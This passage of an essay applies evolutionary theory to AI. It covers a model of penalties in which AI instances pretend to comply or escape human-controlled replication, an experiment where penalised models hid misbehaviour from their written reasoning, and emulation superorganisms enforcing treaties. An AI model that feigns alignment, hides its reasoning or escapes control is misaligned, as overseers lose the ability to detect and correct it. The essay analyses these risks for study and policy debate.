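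This calculation applies only if instances reproduce by themselves and pass on the trait. In a breeder scenario, a developer can delete an evasive variant and restart from an older file, but only if they notice it. According to the same institute summary, the reproduction of AI systems must remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". No animal's body meets that standard, but new bodies replace those whose control fails, whereas nothing would replace a worldwide population of AI systems.

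Boudry accepts the logic but not the conclusion. If some AI systems went feral, he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because host species that parasites exterminated are harder to find and count than those that survived. A tendency among thousands of host species is also weak evidence of how one particular species would fare. Computer viruses are a closer comparison, but most of them can't write new attacks.

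Policing also requires telling good systems from bad ones. Müller and colleagues say in their reply that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand their inner workings well enough. They add that tests of behaviour easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it. Over 100 million tasks, we should expect about 100 such failures.

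Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for their visible traits for thousands of years while knowing nothing about their genes. But Müller and his co-authors had already pointed out that breeders selected animals for traits, such as the taste of milk, that didn't affect how easy the animals were to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry notes that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. However, a chess program can only move pieces, so it can't use its skill to resist control. Agents that can write and run code are a better test of whether more capable systems are harder to control.

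There is some evidence from training. Boudry says that when models seem to deceive, laboratories retrain them, so deception doesn't help a model to survive. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this kind of retraining backfired. The researchers penalised models when their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave, but their reasoning no longer revealed it.

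### How strong a penalty should be

Lo and Zhao formalize the trade-off between weak and strong control. An instance in their model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference AI model. Instances earn resources, which go toward creating more instances in the next cycle. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to replicate and leaves *m* successors, while an aligned one uses a fraction *c* to provide a service to people and leaves *m*(1 − *c*).

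People then penalise instances that they judge to be self-directed by removing a fraction π of their successors. The judges are wrong with probability ε, whichever kind of instance they are judging. There are two other ways for an instance to avoid the penalty. A display type stays self-directed but gives up a fraction *c*_D of its successors to look aligned, and an escape type gives up *c*_E to replicate outside the channels that people control. Divided by *m*, the numbers of successors are:

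- self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- compliant: (1 − *c*)(1 − επ)
- display: 1 − *c*_D
- escape: 1 − *c*_E

The table shows Lo and Zhao's example under three penalties. In the example, serving people costs 0.10, judges are wrong 10% of the time, display costs 0.15 and escape costs 0.20.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.896 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
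| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.828 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance spreads only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-directed instances. A stronger one deters them, but it also falls on compliant instances that the judges misjudge, which makes pretending to comply more advantageous than complying.

If the judges never made mistakes, a compliant instance would always leave 0.90 and the penalty would have no upper limit. A regulator therefore gains more from accurate judgement than from harsher penalties. If the loss from display or escape were 0.10 or less, no penalty would make compliance the most successful type. Anything that makes it easier for AI systems to copy themselves reduces the loss from escape, so the range of workable penalties narrows as the systems become more capable.

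Boudry and his critics disagree partly about whether strict control is worthwhile. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that the principle tends to leave out the benefits people lose when they reject a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which would help prevent an ecosystem scenario but would not affect selection by developers.

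### What happens when restrictions end

Good behaviour that restrictions have produced may not outlast them. Suppose the penalties stop and people no longer treat aligned and self-directed instances differently. In each normal cycle, an aligned instance then leaves (1 − *c*) times as many successors as a self-directed one. If *c* is 0.05, then after 50 cycles, or between 12 and 50 years at the pace Lo and Zhao assume, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value. If 99% of instances were aligned at the start, self-directed instances would be in the majority after about 90 cycles.

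Selection can only favour types that exist, though. If the restrictions had removed every self-directed instance, alignment would last until training or modification produced a less aligned system. A policy that leaves AI systems identical is therefore safer to lift than one that only makes self-directed systems rare. In this model, if one self-directed lineage were still running when a halt ended, the halt would only have delayed its spread.

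Lo and Zhao also ask whether selection could favour aligned systems without penalties. The benefit people get from AI isn't enough by itself. If helpful AI makes a country richer and the country then buys more AI of every kind, selfish lineages gain as much as helpful ones without giving anything up. Helpful lineages spread only if people give them an advantage that selfish ones don't get.

Lo and Zhao find that alignment can give a lineage of AI systems an advantage because copies of one model fail together. They define a lineage as a group of instances with a common policy, such as a family of models. A software fault, a power shortage or a shutdown can hit all of its instances at once, and they may need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, alignment acts as insurance against these failures.

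The simplest case assumes that people judge perfectly and that AI systems can't restore themselves.

1. A shock comes in a fraction *p* of cycles. A share *f* of the lineage's instances are aligned.
2. In a normal cycle, the lineage leaves *m*(1 − *cf*) successors per instance. In a shock, people restore only aligned instances, each of which leaves *h* successors, so the lineage leaves *hf* per instance.
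3. Growth compounds, so the lineage that does best in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth, *p* log(*hf*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*)).
4. Raising *f* slightly adds *p*/*f* per unit to the first term and takes (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*) per unit from the second. The two are equal when *f* = *p*/*c*.

If shocks come in 2% of cycles (*p* = 0.02) and the service uses 10% of an instance's resources (*c* = 0.1), the most successful lineage is aligned in a fifth of its actions. A lineage that never helps dies out in the first shock, while one that always helps survives every shock but grows too slowly between them. The best share of aligned actions rises if shocks are more frequent or the service uses fewer resources, and it reaches 1 when *p* is at least *c*.

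With the same figures, selection favours no alignment at all if people restore the right instances less than about 86% of the time. The insurance also fails if AI systems can restore themselves with about a fifth of the capacity that people provide, however well people choose which instances to restore. Both conditions are hard to meet when shocks are rare, because insurance against a rare event is worth little.

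Rewards in normal times can go further and make selection favour full alignment. Let *s* be the probability that people correctly reward an aligned instance and withhold the reward from a self-directed one, and let *B* be the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output. Selection favours full alignment if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, the fraction of output that the service takes up. Lo and Zhao note that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness. If people are right 90% of the time and the service takes up 10% of output, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

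Both kinds of advantage could disappear as the systems develop. Lineages might invest in restoring themselves, and once that becomes more productive than earning people's help, they switch abruptly in the model from alignment to self-reliance. A growing number of AI systems might also have to share a fixed amount of human help, so that each receives less. The people who reward good systems also bear the burden of doing so, while everyone gets the benefit. If that benefit is equal for all, selection among people removes those who make the effort, as it removes the police in a single group. Institutions could spread the burden, as a tax-funded police force does, but Lo and Zhao's model leaves them out.

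The model's assumptions limit what we can conclude about actual AI systems. In the model, alignment is a heritable tendency to help, and AI systems don't reason about their own survival. The model also assumes that a display type which fools the judges during the period of control can't fool the people who later decide what to restore, and that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently. The Hugging Face break-in gives reason to doubt the last assumption. If all the instances acted together, mixing the two behaviours would no longer help, and selection would favour one or the other throughout.

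Most of the results also assume that AI systems adjust at once to whatever behaviour selection favours. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after control ends, the adjustment typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles, and the systems stayed mostly aligned for the first 50. People could mistake that slow start for stability. Lo and Zhao say that their parameters are difficult to estimate and that the thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The simple result about erosion is the least affected by these doubts, because it requires only a behaviour that puts a system at a disadvantage, rivals that don't bear that disadvantage, and nobody who rewards the behaviour.

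### Whether developers and states are limiting competition

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*

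Evaluators with inside access could make policing more accurate, which is the improvement that matters most in Lo and Zhao's model. But they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Coordinating the pace would, but no company can do that alone. Even at a slower pace, selection would continue, with fewer rounds per decade.

Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would keep whatever it gained by doing so. Policing among bees fails in the same situation. Public embarrassment or fear of stricter law might still have some effect.

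Governments have gone a little further in talking to each other. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that month to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, but he also said they would keep competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

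After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

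Keeping humans involved in military decisions has little to do with which AI systems get copied. The shared testing practices and the incident channel are more relevant because they would help each country detect dangerous systems. But neither country has an agreed power to act in the other's territory when it detects a problem.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his administration's word for AI). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for open cooperation and for sharing AI with developing countries. Xi's proposal would not limit competition either, because spreading open models more widely would let more people breed them.

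The measure closest to biological policing is the United States' restriction on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The two governments disagree about it, and Bessent said that it would continue. AI models need chips roughly as bee larvae need food, so a country that controls the chip supply can limit how many copies of a model its rival runs. The United States has its own reasons for enforcing the restriction, just as a worker bee does for eating another worker's eggs. But it doesn't restrict its own companies in the same way, whereas honeybee workers all risk having their eggs eaten by other workers. The restriction may slow China while giving the United States a reason to go faster.

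The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Nothing officials have announced so far limits how many models either country's companies may train or how quickly they may replace them.

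## What would happen to people if competition among AI systems were suppressed?

In every known transition, the parts lost much of their independence, so it matters whether people would be among the parts. That depends on who or what suppresses the competition, which could be human institutions or a coalition of AI copies acting as one. Some biologists think that people and AI could join into a single unit.

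### Human institutions

If governments suppressed the competition, AI systems would be like the cells in a multicellular organism. People would give up any better AI that continued competition would have produced, but they would keep the power to change the rules. Keeping that power would be difficult as AI systems became more capable.

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly, because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. The comparison is not very comforting, since people keep more than 20 billion chickens and depend heavily on them, yet decide when each one breeds and dies.

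Lo and Zhao, whose model of penalties and rewards appeared above, also ask whether selection favours enough alignment for people to survive. They assume that aligned AI activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If an aligned action adds one unit of benefit and a self-directed one removes half a unit, people gain overall only when more than a third of actions are aligned. In the earlier example of insurance against shocks, the most successful lineage was aligned in only a fifth of its actions, so people would be worse off.

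The outcome then depends on whether AI systems can recover from failures without human help. If they can, a shrinking human population has less help to offer, so AI lineages gain less from alignment, and the decline can continue until nobody is left. If they can't, the decline also weakens the AI systems, and shocks then reduce their numbers. This eases the harm to people, and in the model the human population never falls to zero, though this result doesn't show how people would live.

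People also have to keep judging which AI systems deserve help. Even if judging somewhat benefits the people who do it, it persists in the model only when enough people already do it, because a few judges can't make alignment advantageous for AI lineages. A government that dismissed its inspectors might find it hard to rebuild the practice.

### Copies that act as one

The inspectors might themselves be AI systems. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's sake.

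An owner could raise productivity by saving an emulation at its most alert, running a copy for a task of under an hour, then deleting the copy and starting a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape, but one that saw the next copy as a continuation of itself might not object. Some people already hold similar views. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third of the faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere.

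Copying is cheap, so in an unregulated market owners would run more emulations until wages barely covered the rent on a computer. A lineage that produced twice as much could pay twice the rent, and the others could no longer afford to run. This is why Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulation population. In his account, competition moves up a level and takes place between lineages, as it did when cells formed bodies.

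The same copying could also end competition between lineages. Copies of one saved state begin with the same loyalties, which their makers can test in staged situations. Replacing each copy after a short period of work keeps those loyalties from drifting, because every replacement starts from the same original, much like a single-cell bottleneck. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police this way, with as many as one officer for every other resident.

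He also describes how two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty:

1. Each state contributes copies from its own lineage to a joint inspection team.
2. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, and which protects the members from tampering.
3. All members see the same evidence, and each has its own means of alerting the world to a violation.
4. Other messages must be short and public, so that members can't pass on secrets in code.
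5. The team regularly goes back to its saved state and forgets what it saw, so a country can admit inspectors without giving away military information.

If this worked, it would answer the coordination version of the futility claim, because the parties would not have to trust each other. Repeating it many times could produce a singleton. But the scheme depends on knowing the motives of the saved state. The Hugging Face break-in suggests how badly a developer can misjudge what many copies of a system will do together, and any flaw the tests missed would be in every copy.

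The result for people depends on which rules the copies enforce. Shulman says they could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The mechanism favours neither. He also cites economic models in which cheap emulations push wages for most jobs below what a human needs to live on. Most people would then depend on property or on what they received under the copies' rules.

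War shows how far the interests of a superorganism and its human neighbours could differ. Suppose a first strike would destroy a rival, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism could use the spoils of the war to replace its lost members from saved states. Any humans living in its territory would also face a 90% chance of death, and nobody could restore them.

Emulations would be copies of particular human beings, so the short-lived workers that the superorganism deletes might count as people too. Language models, unlike emulations, may have no concern for their own survival to overcome, which would make a superorganism easier to form. They also don't begin with a human being's values, so Shulman's advice to shape the first emulations carefully through selection and testing would be harder to follow with them.

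### A joint unit of people and AI

Rainey explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that human societies differ and may replace one another, but they don't evolve as units because, unlike beehives, they don't leave offspring societies that resemble them. A human society organized like an insect colony would need one breeding line, with everyone else serving it. He considers this infinitely remote and says it would be "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people alive now.

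He thinks a partnership between unlike units is much more likely, such as the one between two microbes that formed the cell with a nucleus. One law would be enough to start it, by requiring every person to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Pairs of person and device would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so selection could act on each pair as a unit. Copying from only one parent would probably work best, for the same reason that mitochondria come from one parent.

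Rainey argues that AI differs from hammers, which also affect survival and are passed on, because AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can quickly become dependent on each other. He worries most about the copying of AI from parents to children, because a state or religious group could alter what parents pass on and bias children's behaviour towards its own goals.

Rainey and Michael Hochberg, also an evolutionary biologist, took the idea further in the opinion piece *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They describe a future in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They see early signs of this in AI's influence on who meets whom, who gets a job and who gets an education. Selection would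 continue in this future. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their suggestion as a shift from competition between cultures to faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

In 2026 Rainey set out three routes by which such a unit might form, starting from something that a lineage produced itself.

- **AI that lasts without reproducing.** Large AI systems persist, and developers retrain them as they go. They shape the conditions under which people live and have children, but people remain the only ones who reproduce. This is close to the present situation. It would approach a transition only if, for example, institutions let people have children only in combination with a particular AI system.
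- **AI lineages that partner with people.** AI systems would have to copy themselves, vary and inherit traits, and people would have to become reliably tied to them. The partners could have conflicting interests, so they would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partner.
- **AI that children inherit.** This is the device law of 2023. It needs a stable rule that gives each child an AI system derived from its parents' systems.

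Of these, only inheritance would restrain competition among AI systems from the outset, and only if the systems couldn't spread in other ways. A symbiont that can infect new hosts may gain by harming its current host. If families could download a neighbour's AI system, or a company could update every family's system overnight, an AI system's success would no longer depend on the family that had it. The partnership route requires AI systems that already reproduce on their own, which is the ecosystem scenario that a halt is meant to prevent. Müller and his colleagues warn that AI could itself be a new major transition.

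Selection on families would also be slow. Suppose families with one kind of inherited AI start as 1% of the population and raise 10% more children than the rest. They would become the majority after about 48 generations, or some 1,400 years, and developers would have replaced the underlying models many hundreds of times by then. Rainey calls such transitions imminently realizable. He may be right about the conditions for selection, but its effects would take far longer to appear.

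Companies could change faster. They compete today but don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that a company that stored its routines, training and decision rules in an AI system could copy the system to a new site and recruit people there, producing an offspring company that resembled it. With the same 10% advantage and one round of copying a year, the more successful kind would grow from 1% of companies to half in under 50 years. He expects such companies to select, train and keep employees based on how well they follow the AI system's routines. This is the most plausible of his examples because it would require no law or new biology.

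In 2023 Rainey thought a transition between people and AI devices was likely, but his 2026 paper makes no such prediction. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) presents the routes as a way to recognise a transition if one occurs. Becoming one unit of selection would not by itself mean sharing a mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats what further organisation would make a human–AI composite a cognitive individual as a separate question.

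### Cells as a model for cooperating with AI

Softmax, a San Francisco company, hopes to bring about something similar on purpose. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded it to fuse the goals of people and AI, according to Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*. They call their approach organic alignment. Softmax's *scaling alignment* gives the body as one of its best examples. Liver and muscle cells do different things from day to day, but at a deeper level they share the goal of the organism's flourishing.

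Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. A hierarchy fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and the company thinks such failures become more likely as the AI gets smarter. Its researchers train groups of AI agents in simple simulated worlds. They hope that each small group will learn to act as one larger agent, that these agents will form larger groups, and that the process will eventually include people.

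Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail too. In an exchange reproduced in the forum post *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, he compares its failures to cancer and those of hierarchies to coups. A body needs cells that mostly stay aligned and an immune system for when they don't. He thinks an AI system that tries to make itself a singleton is already cancerous. The post's writer replies that this defence would help little if attackers have a large advantage, and asks whether agents would adopt cooperative values deeply or only while cooperation was useful.

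Softmax describes cells as learning to come together, but a liver cell is kept from competing because its genes can reach the next generation only through the same eggs or sperm as every other cell's, not because it has learned to cooperate. People and AI agents don't share a way of reproducing like this. They are more like unrelated partners, which cooperate reliably when they reproduce together and otherwise may leave. Training might instil a shared goal without kinship, but the example of the body doesn't show that it would.

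### What the parts gave up

A cell in a body also gives up more than the word "flourishing" suggests. In a human embryo, the cells between the future fingers die on signal, which shapes the hand. Most honeybee workers never reproduce, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies. In summer a worker lives for about six weeks, while a queen can live for several years. The bacteria that became mitochondria probably had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have only 37.

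Mitochondria have been extremely successful. They have lasted for more than 1.5 billion years, and nearly every animal and plant cell contains them and would die without them. Because cells need them, mitochondria are secure as a kind, but cells routinely break down individual ones that are damaged. Mitochondria also lack the influence over the cell's development or reproduction that they would need to change this arrangement, and they can't leave because they have lost the genes for living alone.

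People could be indispensable in the same way. If AI systems needed human workers to run power stations, they would need enough workers but no particular one, so another could replace any worker who refused. The workers would have a say only if they organised a collective refusal. If AI were the informational hub that Rainey and Hochberg describe, they would be organising through the system they wanted to resist.

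Having built AI would not protect people either. When the complex cell evolved, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey argues that selection on a whole does not depend on where its parts came from, so the part that started the transition need not be the one in control. People might end up like the mitochondrion, as part of a whole that AI controls.

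### From natural to good

In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology announcement, Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" and notes that many transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but led to more complex and stable organisation. That may all be true, but it leaves open whether the result would be good for people, since permanent totalitarianism would also be stable.

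The accelerationists take a similar step when they move from what the universe favours to what people should want. David Hume observed that claims about what is don't by themselves imply claims about what ought to be. Each argument needs a further premise, such as that whatever evolution tends to produce is good. That premise can't settle this dispute, because evolution has produced both competition and its suppression, as with tumours and the immune cells that destroy them.

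The best defence of accelerationism appeals to human welfare rather than the will of the universe. As energy use and knowledge have grown, people have lived longer and gone hungry less. Nobody can predict which innovations will matter most, so a society that permits many experiments will probably find more of what is good. Many opponents of accelerationism would accept the premise that people's lives should go well. But this argument supports competition only as long as competition improves people's lives.

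Shulman describes a case, drawn from Robin Hanson, in which competition would stop benefiting people. Colonists spreading through space could spend their resources on lives worth living or on spreading faster. Suppose that in each round a colony that spends everything on expansion founds two new colonies, and a colony that spends half founds one. Starting from one of each, about 98% of colonies after ten rounds are the kind that spends everything on expansion. They have captured the most energy, but hardly anyone in them has a life worth living. An accelerationist could answer that capturing energy or spreading intelligence is good whether or not anyone benefits. That view is consistent, but it is a claim about value that physics can't support.

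Someone who finds the transitions comforting can argue that suppressing competition among cells made animals possible, and with them everything anyone has ever enjoyed. The cells lost out, but as far as anyone knows they feel nothing, so no one was wronged. People also gain from institutions that suppress some kinds of competition, such as private violence. Suppression can also be mild, as when honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers without otherwise harming the layers.

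This is a good case for restraining AI systems that have no interests of their own. It doesn't carry over to arrangements that make people the parts, because people mind what happens to them, and the history of cells and bodies doesn't show how much such arrangements would harm them. The institutions people value also differ from bodies in that people can object to them, reform them and sometimes leave. Biological unions became hard to reverse once their parts could no longer live separately. A halt to competition among AI systems that became permanent in the same way might outlast any government, but people couldn't undo it if it turned out badly.
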